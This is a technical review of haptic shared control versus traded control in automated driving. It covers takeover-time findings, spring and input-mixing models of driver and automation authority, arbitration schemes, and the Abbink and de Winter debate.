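# Haptic and Shared Control as an Alternative to All-or-Nothing Handover

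## What it means to share control and why handovers go wrong

In shared control, a person and an automatic controller perform the same control task at the same time. For example, a driver and an electric motor both turn one steering wheel, a pilot and a flight computer both push on one stick, or the operator of a distant robot arm feels the handle pull towards a path that software has worked out. In the more familiar arrangement, traded control, the automation does the whole task for a while and then the person takes over. The idea of sharing control goes back at least to work on undersea robots in the 1970s. Much of its appeal today comes from the weakness of traded control at the moment of handover. Shared control has its own weakness, because the person and the controller can push the wheel in opposite directions, and the person may no longer know who is steering.

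A car is travelling at 50 km/h with its automatic steering on. The lane markings fade, and the car begins to drift towards a van parked 40 metres ahead. At that speed, it will reach the van in a little under three seconds.

Suppose first that the automatic steering switches off when the driver steers. The car has steered well for twenty minutes and the driver's hands are in their lap. They look up, see the van, grab the wheel and turn it against the motor, which is still holding the faulty course. When their force passes a threshold, the motor cuts out. The same push now meets almost no resistance, so the car swerves further than the driver intended. The driver must then steer round the van and back into the lane without help.

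Now suppose that the driver and the motor both turn the wheel throughout, and that the driver can overcome the motor's force. The driver feels the wheel creep towards the van, tightens their grip and steers away. The motor keeps pushing towards the faulty course, but the driver overcomes it. Once the car is past the van and the markings are visible again, the driver relaxes and lets the motor do more of the steering. There was no handover, but the driver and motor worked against each other for a second or two, and with a stronger motor the car might have passed closer to the van or hit it.

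Part of the second driver's advantage comes from already having their hands on the wheel, not from sharing control. A carmaker can require hands on the wheel under traded control too.

Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, built systems similar to both arrangements into a driving simulator. In the autopilot condition, drivers took over by pressing a button on the wheel. In the shared condition, they instead took more control by gripping harder and tensing their arms, and gave it back by relaxing.

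### Sharing, trading and what counts as neither

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished shared from traded control of remotely operated robots in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. As quoted in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), they wrote that human and computer share control when they work "on the same task at the same time", and trade it when they work on the same task at different times.

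Whether control is shared depends on the task, and driving involves more than one. A driver may steer together with a motor while adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, handles the speed alone. De Winter and colleagues describe this as sharing the steering and trading the speed. Some researchers have used "sharing" more loosely. The engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki included cases where the driver steers and the automation works the pedals. According to *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020), most others in the field would call that cooperation. The narrower sense is more useful here because the driver's and the automation's inputs can conflict only when both act on the same control.

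Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, narrowed the definition further. They require the human and robot to interact "congruently in a perception-action cycle" on a dynamic task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. "Congruently" means continuously and on the same specific task. A perception-action cycle is the loop of sensing the situation, acting on it and sensing the result, and both parties must take part in it. The requirement that either could perform the task alone excludes machines that do something no person could.

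Lane-departure alarms and stability augmentation do not meet this definition. A lane-departure alarm detects that the car is leaving its lane, but the driver has to decide what to do and then do it, so the alarm helps only with perception. Stability augmentation is used in some military aircraft that are aerodynamically unstable, which means that small disturbances grow unless a computer corrects them faster than any pilot can. The pilot and computer act simultaneously but on different tasks, and the pilot cannot fly the aircraft if the computer fails.

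Automatic emergency braking is the device most easily mistaken for shared control. It acts when a collision is perhaps 0.8 seconds away, which is too late for a human to respond. It is useless for ordinary car-following, and, as de Winter and colleagues point out, no driver holds down the accelerator and trusts the emergency brake to prevent a collision. When it overrides the driver, it resembles a trade of control in which the automation abruptly takes over. Evidence that emergency braking prevents crashes, however strong, is therefore not evidence for shared control.

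Shared control comes in two main forms. In haptic shared control, the person and the automation both push on one physical control, whose position still directly commands the vehicle. In input mixing, the person gives a command and software then blends it with the automation's.

### Where the driving levels fit

Discussions of automated cars usually rely on the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which run from no automation (Level 0) to full automation everywhere (Level 5). Levels 2 and 3 matter most here. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene at once. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under limited conditions, such as heavy traffic on a motorway, and the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request, a signal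 to resume manual control. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international version of the SAE document, calls this person a "fallback-ready user". If that person does not respond, a Level 3 car may do no more than stop in its lane.

The levels define roles that people do not always fulfil. SAE International states that someone who neglects the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The levels also do not specify whether control is shared or traded, so both versions of the parked-van scene could take place in a Level 2 car.

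A Level 3 handover should begin with a warning, but at Level 2 there may be none, because the automation can fail without detecting its own failure (a silent failure), and the driver has to notice.

### What makes an instant handover hard

A driver who takes over has to notice the signal or hazard, work out what is happening, choose a response, get hands and feet back to the controls, and then steer or brake. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) note that the time people need to get physically ready varies little between scenarios. They therefore measure takeover time up to the first deliberate input, which researchers commonly detect as a wheel movement of more than two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than a tenth of the way down. This longer interval does depend on the scene outside. In one experiment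 they tabulate, young drivers with no other task averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

Much of what a returning driver lacks is situation awareness. Mica Endsley's standard account defines this as perceiving the relevant things in the surroundings, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. A driver may see a parked car, notice that its front wheels are turned outwards, infer that it could pull out, and get ready to brake. Someone who has just looked up from a film may have seen only the car. Researchers measure this awareness by freezing a simulator mid-drive and asking people what was around them.

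De Winter and colleagues list loss of situation awareness among six pitfalls of automation, but they also cite experiments in which automated driving improved it. This can happen when people have a reason to keep watching, probably because they no longer spend effort on steering. However, a system that performs well for hours gives them less and less reason to watch.

Mode confusion is a wrong belief about which automatic function is active or what it will do. It is a separate problem that can affect even a driver who is watching the road closely. It can lead to a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is made while the machine is in another. For example, a tug on the wheel might cancel a car's automatic steering but leave the cruise control running. A driver who believes that both are off will expect the car to slow down, and one who believes that both are still on will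 let go of the wheel. Mode errors become more likely as the number of modes grows and when the machine can change mode without a command from the person. Current cars combine lane keeping, emergency braking and other functions, and drivers have trouble telling which are working.

Even a prompt and correct takeover can leave the car unsteady for a while. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite two earlier experiments on the first 20 seconds after drivers resumed control. In one, drivers steered less erratically when they chose when to take over than when the automation set the timing. In the other, performance was worse after an automation failure than when people who had been driving manually all along corrected for a gust of wind. This comparison suggests that recent absence from the task impairs driving, beyond the effect of the disturbance itself. Twenty seconds is several times longer than the takeover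 times most studies report.

### How long takeovers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest quantitative synthesis, covering 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The mean takeover times for its 520 experimental conditions averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

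Human reaction speed alone cannot explain a range that wide. The slowest average comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and many evidently saw no need to hurry. At the fast end, one group that had to brake for a bright red stop sign averaged 0.87 seconds. Across the whole set, takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds in high-urgency situations and 3.95 seconds in low-urgency ones. A measured takeover time therefore reflects both how fast people can respond and how fast they think they need to, so it is risky to treat a long one as evidence that the driver could not respond sooner.

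Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which gives better evidence of cause than comparing different experiments.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |
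| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only request* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer experiments.

Participants were a full second faster on their second attempt, often within the same session. This practice effect should worry anyone who designs for real roads, because an owner whose car rarely needs help may meet each real emergency almost as a beginner.

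In the parked-van scene, a driver who took the high-urgency average of 2.25 seconds would cover about 31 of the 40 metres before making any input. Another half second would leave about two metres. Martens and Zhang (2020), who also worked on the synthesis, stress in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individuals can take far longer than the average and that the collisions lie among these outliers. The synthesis found that drivers' times varied more in conditions with slower averages (a correlation of 0.82). In one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, the median was 3.5 seconds and individual times ranged from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds.

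Zhang and colleagues also left out experiments in which participants had to keep a hand on the wheel. Their figures therefore describe people returning from hands-off driving, and do not measure how quickly someone already holding a moving wheel, as in shared control, would correct it.

In the newer review, Liang and colleagues take the 2.72-second average from the earlier synthesis and conclude that no single takeover time fits all situations. They compare it with 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers recorded, where the overall average was 1.14 seconds and the manufacturers' own averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Only 5 of the 129 earlier experiments used a real car, and Liang and colleagues take the difference in averages as a sign that real cars and simulators can give quite different results. That caution seems right, but the two sets also differ in who was driving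 and what the drivers were responding to, so the gap doesn't measure simulator error alone.

Their more useful contribution concerns the time budget, meaning the time between the takeover request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. Experimenters have often used 7 seconds, and the budgets they end up recommending run from 5 to 15. Liang and colleagues split the budget in two:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

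When they applied this to the recommended budgets, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds. By this estimate, more than two thirds of the time a driver needs comes after the first deliberate touch of the controls. The exact ratio means little because the calculation rests on about ten experiments with different criteria for a good outcome, but the result is consistent with the evidence of unsteady steering after a takeover.

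A very long time budget doesn't solve the problem either, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm and the benefits level off. Liang and colleagues would prefer a budget that adapts to the driver and the traffic, but the car would then have to predict the driver's takeover time before making the request.

### The same problem in cars, aircraft and robots

Trading control is the normal arrangement in airliners, and it mostly works there. De Winter and colleagues attribute this to careful pilot selection and training, two-pilot crews, support from procedures and air traffic control, and the fact that pilots usually have more time. Even so, pilots lose track of the situation and of which mode is active, and mode errors have contributed to accidents. Car drivers face the same difficulties without a colleague or a checklist, in less orderly surroundings and with only seconds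 to respond. Yet Marcano and colleagues reported that most advanced driver assistance systems on sale in 2020 traded control. They saw the main drawback as drivers trusting these systems too much and then failing to resume control at short notice.

A person taking over a remotely operated robot may know the scene only through cameras and other sensors, sometimes with a delay. If a computer has been moving the arm by itself, the handle in the operator's hand may also no longer match the arm's position. The operator or the system must then realign the two before manual control can resume.

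Abbink and colleagues accept that trading control is sometimes better than sharing it. If the automation can recognise every situation that needs a person, early enough for that person to get back into the task, the person can do something else until then. The argument for sharing control applies when the automation's limits change quickly and without warning, for example when the lane markings fade 40 metres before a parked van.

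## How human and machine inputs combine on one control

A haptic steering system repeats the same short cycle many times a second. Griffiths and Gillespie built a simple one for a driving simulator with a motorised wheel, which they describe in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* (2005). It works like this:

1. The computer finds where the car is on the road and which way it is heading.
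2. It finds the nearest point on the centre line and moves 10 metres further along the road to an "aim point". If the front wheels always point at the aim point, the car follows a path back to the centre of the road.
3. From the direction of the aim point and the car's heading, it works out the steering-wheel angle it prefers.
4. The motor turns the wheel towards that angle with a torque that grows in proportion to the remaining difference, as a spring would. The stiffness is 1.2 newton-metres (Nm) per radian (57 degrees), and the torque never exceeds 0.82 Nm.
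5. The driver feels this torque through the hands and goes along with it, ignores it or resists it.
6. The wheel settles where the torques balance. Its angle steers the car, the car moves, and the cycle starts again.

The motor is weak. On a steering wheel 38 cm across, its torque of 0.82 Nm amounts to a push of about 4.3 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of a full tin of soup. Griffiths and Gillespie had good reason to keep it that low, because they placed obstacles on the centre line that the automation could not detect, and the driver had to override the motor to get round each one.

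The fourth step, turning the computer's preferred angle into a torque, makes this shared control. Abbink and Mulder (2010) point out in *Neuromuscular Analysis as a Guideline in designing Shared Control* that a computer that sent the angle straight to the tyres would be driving the car by itself. Using a torque lets the driver take part, but it also makes the result harder to predict. If nobody is holding the wheel, an engineer can calculate how far a given torque will turn it. When a driver holds the wheel, their arms become part of the mechanism, and the same torque may turn it a lot or hardly at all.

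### Two springs on one wheel

A simple model treats the driver as a spring too. Call the wheel's angle θ, the angle the driver is trying to reach θ_h and the automation's preferred angle θ_a. The driver's arms have stiffness k_h and the motor has stiffness k_a. Then:

driver's torque = k_h (θ_h − θ)

motor's torque = k_a (θ_a − θ)

If we ignore the tyres' tendency to straighten the wheel, it comes to rest where the two torques add up to zero:

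θ = (k_h θ_h + k_a θ_a) / (k_h + k_a)

This is an average of the two preferred angles, weighted by each party's share of the total stiffness. *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi, 2020) gives a fuller equation that also includes damping, inertia and road torque. It reduces to the formula above when the wheel is still and the road exerts no torque.

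Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead. The driver steers for +10° to pass it on the left, while the automation steers for −10° to pass it on the right. Either path would avoid the obstacle. But if the driver's arms and the motor are equally stiff, the wheel settles at 0° and the car drives into it. The table shows what happens as the driver stiffens their arms against a motor with a stiffness of 1.2 Nm per radian.

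| Driver's stiffness compared with the motor's | Wheel angle | Torque each exerts against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0° | 0.21 Nm |
| 3 times | +5° | 0.31 Nm |
| 19 times | +9° | 0.40 Nm |

A driver three times as stiff as the motor gets only half the angle they wanted. Aiming further is more efficient than stiffening alone. With equal stiffness, a driver who steers as if for +30° ends up at +10°. Holding the wheel there takes 0.42 Nm by either method, because the motor's torque depends only on its own stiffness and the 20° between the wheel and the motor's target angle. If the motor were ten times as stiff and its torque had no cap, holding the same angle would take 4.2 Nm, or about 22 newtons at the rim of the same 38 cm wheel.

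A real driver would see that the car was not turning and push harder, so the wheel would not stay at 0°. But at 50 km/h, the car travels seven metres during a half-second delay. The tyres' self-centering also acts as a third spring, pulling the wheel towards 0°. Abbink and Mulder's simulator wheel had a centering stiffness of 4.2 Nm per radian. Adding that to the example means the driver who is three times as stiff turns the wheel 2.7° instead of 5°.

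Izadi and colleagues found the same stalemate in a computer simulation. When the driver's and the automation's commands were in opposite directions and the motor's stiffness was fixed, the commands cancelled and the wheel stayed close to 0°. The wheel turned when the automation could lower its stiffness during the conflict. However, the simulation gave the automation the driver's intended angle and arm stiffness, both of which a real car would have to estimate.

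Averaging the driver's and the automation's steering angles is safe when every angle between the two is safe, but dangerous when an obstacle lies between them. If the driver wants +10° to follow a bend and the automation's target is +8°, then +9° works well. Mbanisi, Kimpara and colleagues (2022), in *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems*, similarly distinguish conflicts over which manoeuvre to make from conflicts over the exact path of an agreed manoeuvre. In their simulation of a driver's body and arms during overtaking, sharing the wheel improved the driving and reduced the driver's workload when there was no conflict, but conflict led to unsafe manoeuvres and more work.

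### How stiff to make the automation

The level of haptic authority, k_a in the spring model, is how stiffly the automation holds the control near its preferred position. A high level keeps a relaxed driver close to the automation's path, which helps when the path is right. When the path is wrong, the driver has to push hard against the automation to correct it. A low level is easy to override but gives little help to a driver who is tired or looking away.

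Abbink and Mulder report that designers have mostly set the level by trial and error, and suspect that some have set it too high. In earlier experiments, many drivers did not feel completely in control, and some struggled to avoid collisions the system had not predicted.

Their own system had two adjustable settings. One scaled the force that pushed the wheel towards the preferred angle, and the other added stiffness around that angle, which made the wheel harder to move away from it. They combined these into weak, medium and strong versions and had three men drive through automatic lane changes with each, sometimes relaxing, sometimes resisting and sometimes actively giving way to the torque. Stronger guidance brought a relaxed or yielding driver closer to the system's path, but it also made it harder for a resisting driver to stay in the original lane. The test had only three drivers, so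 it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't establish how strong a designer should make the guidance.

The best level also depends on how much the driver's arms resist the wheel's movement, which varies enormously. Abbink and Mulder measured this in ten students who held a wheel while a motor disturbed it unpredictably. They asked the students to hold the wheel still, to relax, or to give way so that the force on the wheel stayed close to zero. For slow disturbances, the arms moved about a thousand times as far per unit of torque when the students gave way as when they tried to hold the wheel still.

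People have several ways of changing their impedance, which is their resistance to being moved and consists of stiffness, damping and inertia. They can tense opposing muscles at the same time, which stiffens the joint without moving it. Reflexes triggered by sensors that detect stretch in the muscles and force in the tendons also change impedance, and they let a driver respond to a tug on the wheel faster than they could by watching the road. The force reflex helps explain how people can yield even more than a relaxed arm would.

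With a range like that, k_a alone is a poor guide to where the wheel will end up. Torque that suits a driver who is slightly tense will be too strong for the same driver when relaxed. Abbink and Mulder suggest tuning the motor for a target driver state, so that the wheel reaches the preferred angle either when the driver is relaxed or only when the driver actively gives way. The second choice needs smaller forces and keeps the driver more involved. In either case, they would cap the stiffness using measurements of how strongly people can resist, so that the driver can still move the wheel.

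### Mixing the commands in software

Input mixing does the averaging in software. If u_h is the driver's command, u_a the automation's and α the automation's share of authority, the command that reaches the tyres is:

u = (1 − α) u_h + α u_a

At α = 0 the driver steers alone, and at α = 1 the automation does. Some papers use α for the driver's share instead. The arithmetic is the same as for the springs, with α in place of k_a / (k_h + k_a). An equal mix of +10° and −10° again gives 0°, and α = 0.25 gives +5°.

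The driver's experience is very different, though. In the haptic version, the driver can feel the motor pushing back and can change the weights by tensing their arms. In the mixed version, the wheel sits at +10°, where the driver put it, while the car goes straight on. Gripping harder doesn't change the weights, because the software sets α. The relation between the wheel and the tyres is also no longer fixed, so the same turn of the wheel can turn the car differently from one moment to the next. Abbink and Mulder warn that drivers may not be aware that such a system is acting, especially if they feel no force from it.

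The driver also can't be sure of overriding the automation. With α at 0.5, turning the wheel to +30° would give +10° at the tyres, but only while the automation's command stayed at −10°. A lane-keeping controller would probably counter the extra steering with a larger command the other way. Marcano and colleagues describe this as a difference in who has the final say. A driver who pushes hard enough can override the automation if there is a mechanical link, but without one the automation can override the driver. This is an advantage if the driver is about to steer off the road, and the automation can correct the steering without a motor pushing against the driver's arms.

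Input mixing needs steer-by-wire, in which an electronic signal replaces the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the tyres. Marcano and colleagues note that in a conventional car the formula cannot literally combine the driver's and the motor's torques, although it can describe roughly how much each contributes to the steering.

Designers can also add the two commands together. In *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025) add the automation's acceleration or braking to the driver's during lane changes. The driver's input always counts in full, but the automation can still cancel it with an equal and opposite command, which limits the driver's authority.

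Combining plans instead of commands is a more promising way around the averaging problem. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, mention models that treat the joint action of driver and automation as a probability distribution. Unlike a weighted average, such a model can, in principle, keep "left" and "right" as separate options and choose one.

### Changing the weights while driving

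Arbitration is the rule that sets how much weight the driver's and the automation's inputs each get. No fixed weighting suits both a quiet motorway and a swerve that the driver and the automation disagree about, so many systems adjust it during the drive. To do this, they need some sign of when the automation should have more or less authority.

One obvious option is to have the system steer more strongly as danger increases. In Abbink and Mulder's design, the wheel stiffens around the preferred angle as the car strays from the system's path, so the driver feels both the correction and how urgent it is. Other systems in the review by Marcano and colleagues judge danger by the time left before a collision or before the car crosses a lane marking.

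However, the automation measures danger with the same sensors and plan that may be at fault. When a driver steers round one of Griffiths and Gillespie's undetected obstacles, the apparent error grows as the car moves away from the centre line. A system that stiffened the wheel in response to this error would resist the driver most strongly when the driver was right to steer away.

#### Reading the driver's torque

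Another approach detects disagreement between the driver and the system from the forces on the wheel. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, built a lane-keeping system that does this and also lets the driver change lanes without switching it off.

A sensor measures the torque between the driver's hands and the steering column, and the computer already has the motor's torque. It multiplies each torque by the car's sideways speed and averages the result over a short time. The result is positive for a party pushing the way the car is moving and negative for one pushing the other way. Suppose the car is moving right at 0.5 metres per second, the driver is pushing right with 2 Nm and the motor is pushing left with 1 Nm. The driver's result is +1.0 and the motor's is −0.5, so the driver is overcoming the motor's opposition.

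The signs of the two scores give four states. The system treats the driver's score as negative only below −0.2 and the motor's score as negative only below −0.1, to allow for sensor noise.

| | Driver's score positive | Driver's score negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Motor's score positive** | Driver leads and the motor agrees | Motor leads, and the driver either follows or resists |
| **Motor's score negative** | Driver leads and the motor opposes | "Passive" |

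The system changes its behaviour only when the driver leads and the motor opposes. It then reduces the strength of its assistance, K, along an S-shaped curve:

K = K_0 / (1 + exp(−a w + b))

Here K_0 is the normal strength and w is the motor's score. The constants a and b keep K close to K_0 when w is zero and let it fall smoothly as the motor's opposition grows. When K falls to 30 per cent of K_0, the system infers that the driver wants to change lanes and moves its target one lane width, 3 metres, in the direction the car is moving. As the car nears the new lane, the motor's opposition decreases, K rises again, and the system resumes lane keeping.

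In a driving simulator, this rule made driver-initiated lane changes smooth and significantly improved lane keeping, without significantly changing the driver's torque or the wheel angle. Its serious weakness is that when the motor leads, the system can't tell whether the driver is following or resisting. Relaxed arms drag on a wheel that the motor is turning, which produces the same kind of opposing torque at the sensor as active resistance. Nishimura and colleagues say that separating the two would require measuring the torque of the driver's muscles. Assistance stays at full strength in this state, so a driver who is resisting gets no reduction until they overpower the motor.

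The system could also misinterpret the driver's resistance. A driver who swerves round a pothole, meaning to come straight back, might oppose the motor long enough for the system to pick the next lane as its target and steer towards it.

#### Reading the driver's muscles

Muscle activity is one possible way to fill that gap. In *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020), Wang, Suga and colleagues estimated how hard ten young men were gripping the wheel, using an armband that detects electrical activity in the forearm muscles. The men drove a double lane change in a simulator at 50 km/h. One version of the guidance weakened as the driver's grip tightened, and another strengthened. In the table, "grip" is muscle activity as a fraction of the driver's maximum.

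| Guidance | Strength | Driver's torque | Largest wheel angle in one direction | Distance from lane centre after first lane change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.10 Nm | 39.6° | 0.44 m |
| Fixed, normal | 0.5 | 0.79 Nm | 41.8° | 0.40 m |
| Fixed, strong | 1.0 | 0.60 Nm | 47.2° | 0.34 m |
| Weaker with tighter grip | 1 − grip | 0.66 Nm | 38.3° | 0.28 m |
| Stronger with tighter grip | grip | 0.88 Nm | 40.3° | 0.41 m |

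Guidance that weakened with a tighter grip did best overall, and the men reported a lower workload with it than with fixed guidance or none. However, muscle activity was only about 8 per cent of the maximum in both adaptive versions, so the strength of the guidance averaged above 0.9 in this version and below 0.1 in the other. The experiment therefore largely compared strong guidance with weak guidance, which is not enough to conclude that a tight grip means "let me steer".

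Fixed strong guidance is a fairer comparison. Adaptive guidance significantly reduced the largest wheel angle relative to it, but the difference in lane position could easily have been chance. Easing off when the driver grips harder may therefore have some benefit of its own, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only ten men performing one manoeuvre.

A tight grip can also have several causes. *Influence of steering wheel stiffness and road width on drivers' neuromuscular stiffness* notes that drivers stiffen their arms on narrow roads, even when there is no disagreement with the machine. Abbink and Mulder cite research in which people tensed their muscles during unfamiliar movements and relaxed with practice. A nervous beginner might therefore lose the guidance when they most want it.

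#### Inferring what the driver intends

The last approach is to estimate where the driver is trying to go and adjust the motor accordingly. In Izadi and Ghasemi's *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020), the computer predicts a short way ahead and chooses the motor stiffness and damping that minimise the sum of three penalties: the wheel's distance from the driver's intended angle, its distance from the automation's target angle, and the torque between the driver and the automation.

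In their simulations, the motor became less stiff when the aim was to give control to the driver, which reduced the conflict between motor and driver. It became stiffer when the aim was to take control because the driver was not steering enough to avoid an obstacle. But the simulations specified in advance which way control should pass. The method shifts authority smoothly once someone has decided who should have it, but making that decision is harder. The method also assumes that the driver's intended angle is known. For a planned experiment on a real wheel, Izadi and colleagues proposed meeting this requirement by telling participants which path to follow, but a car on the road cannot do this.

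### Steering as a game

Recent work often models the driver and the automation as players in a game. Each tries to minimize its own cost function, which also depends on how the other turns the wheel. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

*An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi, 2025) uses such a game to return control to a driver gradually. Each player minimizes the sum of the squared deviation from a reference path and the squared torque used to correct it. The system shifts authority by changing the weight on each player's deviations, whereas input mixing blends their commands. If the driver strays from the path or points the car in the wrong direction, the automation's share of authority goes back up. On a standard lane-change course, this reduced the deviations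 and the driver's effort compared with conventional transition strategies.

In *Flip Co-op*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) go further and treat taking control as a move in the game. They argue that existing rules for blending or switching control lack theoretical guarantees. Their method calculates when each party should take over, allowing for uncertainty about what the human intends.

An equilibrium guarantees less than it may seem to. Take the obstacle example again, and give each player a cost of q times the squared distance from their preferred angle plus r times their squared torque. If the wheel has centering stiffness k_c and comes to rest, the torque that minimises a player's own cost is:

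torque = (q / (r k_c)) × (preferred angle − actual angle)

This is the same spring as before, and its stiffness depends on how heavily the player weighs the path against effort. Two players with equal costs settle at 0°, and the car hits the obstacle. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing their own input alone. The problem is that, for a driver who wants +10°, the cost function makes 0° only a quarter as bad as −10°, although −10° would have cleared the obstacle. The cost function would also need a term for the collision itself, and the automation can only include obstacles it has detected.

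Another option is to let the driver move first. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier lane-changing scheme built as a Stackelberg game, in which one player leads and the other responds. The driver chooses a path and the automation supports it, so both steer to the same side of the obstacle. This works only if the automation identifies the driver's choice correctly. Wu and colleagues' own system estimates whether the driver finds the task easy or difficult, and its design allows for errors in that estimate. They prove that the car's movements will not amplify disturbances in the surrounding traffic despite such errors, provided that drivers switch between the two states as the model assumes.

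## The theoretical case for sharing control and for trading it

The same automation can either steer alone while the driver supervises (traded control) or share the wheel with the driver (haptic shared control). De Winter and colleagues argued about which is better for ten years in front of their students, and published the debate in 2022. Abbink defends haptic shared control, de Winter defends traded control, and Petermeijer tries to settle the dispute. Petermeijer accuses both of choosing the results that suit them, but their disagreement helps identify what experiments need to find out.

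### Six pitfalls and Abbink's remedy

Abbink and de Winter agree on six pitfalls of automation, which researchers have studied mostly in traded control, but they disagree about whether sharing control avoids them.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Why Abbink expects shared control to help |
|---|---|---|
| Lost awareness | The driver loses track of the traffic or of what the automation is doing. | The driver feels what the automation is doing and when it reaches its limits. |
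| Deskilling | The driver gets worse at driving through lack of practice. | The driver keeps steering. |
| Unbalanced workload | The driver has almost nothing to do until something fails, and then has too much. | The driver always has a moderate amount to do. |
| Behavioural adaptation | The driver uses up the safety gain, for example by driving faster. | Drivers will still adapt, but designers can anticipate it. |
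| Misuse | The driver trusts the automation more than it deserves. | Feeling its limitations gives the driver a realistic idea of how reliable it is. |
| Disuse | The driver switches off automation that would have helped. | The driver can correct the automation without switching it off, and steady feedback replaces some of the alarms. |

The evidence for deskilling is limited. Proving it would take a long study comparing a group that gave up the automation with one that kept using it, which is hard to arrange. Short-haul pilots fly better by hand than long-haul pilots, but the two groups also fly different aircraft. In a 1958 laboratory experiment, people who had learned to keep a model plane level did worse after a break of one or two years. They recovered in about 15 minutes, but a driver in an emergency has only seconds.

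Evidence of behavioural adaptation goes back further. When ships got radar in the mid-twentieth century, their crews sailed faster. Drivers in a simulator also chose higher speeds with adaptive cruise control than without it.

Designers have to guard against both misuse and disuse, and these aims can conflict. Early warnings give drivers time to respond but produce false alarms, which lead some drivers to switch the system off. But drivers may rely too much on a system that seems perfect. In one experiment, drivers braked later for a hazard when the automation had been completely reliable than when it had worked only half the time, perhaps because they expected the car to deal with it.

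Abbink blames these problems on trading control. Drivers who share control can feel an error through the wheel and correct it by reflex. The automation stays on and can use the correction to adjust its path next time. Abbink compares this to how a horse and rider learn about each other through the forces between them.

Abbink's argument for shared control applies only while the driver is responsible for what the car does. Once a carmaker is willing to take responsibility whenever the automation is active, he considers traded control the best solution.

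In 2012, Abbink had proposed four guidelines for designing automation that works with a person. The person should:

1. always remain in control, but be able to experience or start smooth shifts in how much the automation does
2. get continuous feedback about what the automation is doing and where its limits are
3. interact with the automation continuously
4. perform better, work less hard, or both.

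The second and third guidelines nearly define shared control, so anyone who accepts them has already accepted most of Abbink's conclusion. A spring-like motor on the steering wheel satisfies both whenever it is on, but its strength determines whether it satisfies the first guideline.

Experiments can test the fourth guideline, but Abbink's main aim is for drivers to be able to catch the automation's errors, rather than to perform better in ordinary driving. The small everyday benefits give them a reason to use the system. In 2012 he acknowledged that nobody had yet proved that feeling the automation's actions helps people keep their skills and awareness. Ten years later, Petermeijer still found little evidence for this. He suggests that after long use, drivers could stop paying attention even with their hands on the wheel.

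### De Winter's case for trading

De Winter's main objection is that a driver who stays in control can still make mistakes. Many fatal crashes have ordinary causes, such as distraction or running a red light, and a system that always lets the driver overrule it still allows those errors. He draws on a 1995 paper by Sheridan, who had earlier helped to define sharing and trading. Sheridan noted that designers deliberately keep the operators of nuclear power plants and high-speed trains out of the control loop in critical situations, because people can be slow and unreliable.

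De Winter also thinks that sharing control offers little benefit. It improves lane keeping modestly compared with manual driving, but a machine can keep a car centred in its lane better than a person, so if accurate lane keeping were the goal, there would be no reason to include the driver.

Petermeijer finds a flaw in the argument that automation would prevent the crashes attributed to human error. The law makes drivers responsible for controlling their cars, so as long as a car works as designed, nobody can blame it for an accident. The share of crashes put down to human error therefore partly reflects how the law assigns responsibility. We can't use it to work out how many of those crashes automation would have avoided, or how many new ones automation would cause.

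De Winter also argues that shared control has several of the same pitfalls as traded control. The most interesting is that drivers can lose track of whether the system is on. When the driver and the system steer the same way, a spring-like motor barely pushes, so it feels much the same as one that has switched off. Cars with this kind of steering therefore need status lights and warnings too, which weakens Abbink's claim that drivers can rely on touch.

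De Winter's argument about deskilling is weaker. He cites research on motor learning which found that physically guiding people's movements does not help them learn and may hinder them. Designers of training systems take this problem seriously. *Cyber Racing Coach* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses haptic shared control to teach high-performance driving, and gradually reduces the steering assistance according to how well the learner drives. But most drivers already know how to steer, and losing a skill is different from failing to learn one. De Winter calls it speculative to say that people lose less skill by sharing control than by trading it, but his own suggestion that they might lose more is just as speculative.

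Drivers may also adapt to shared control by driving faster, as they did in one simulator experiment. Abbink accepts this but thinks designers can deal with it. De Winter replies that if speeding is the worry, a device that keeps the car within the speed limit would prevent it directly.

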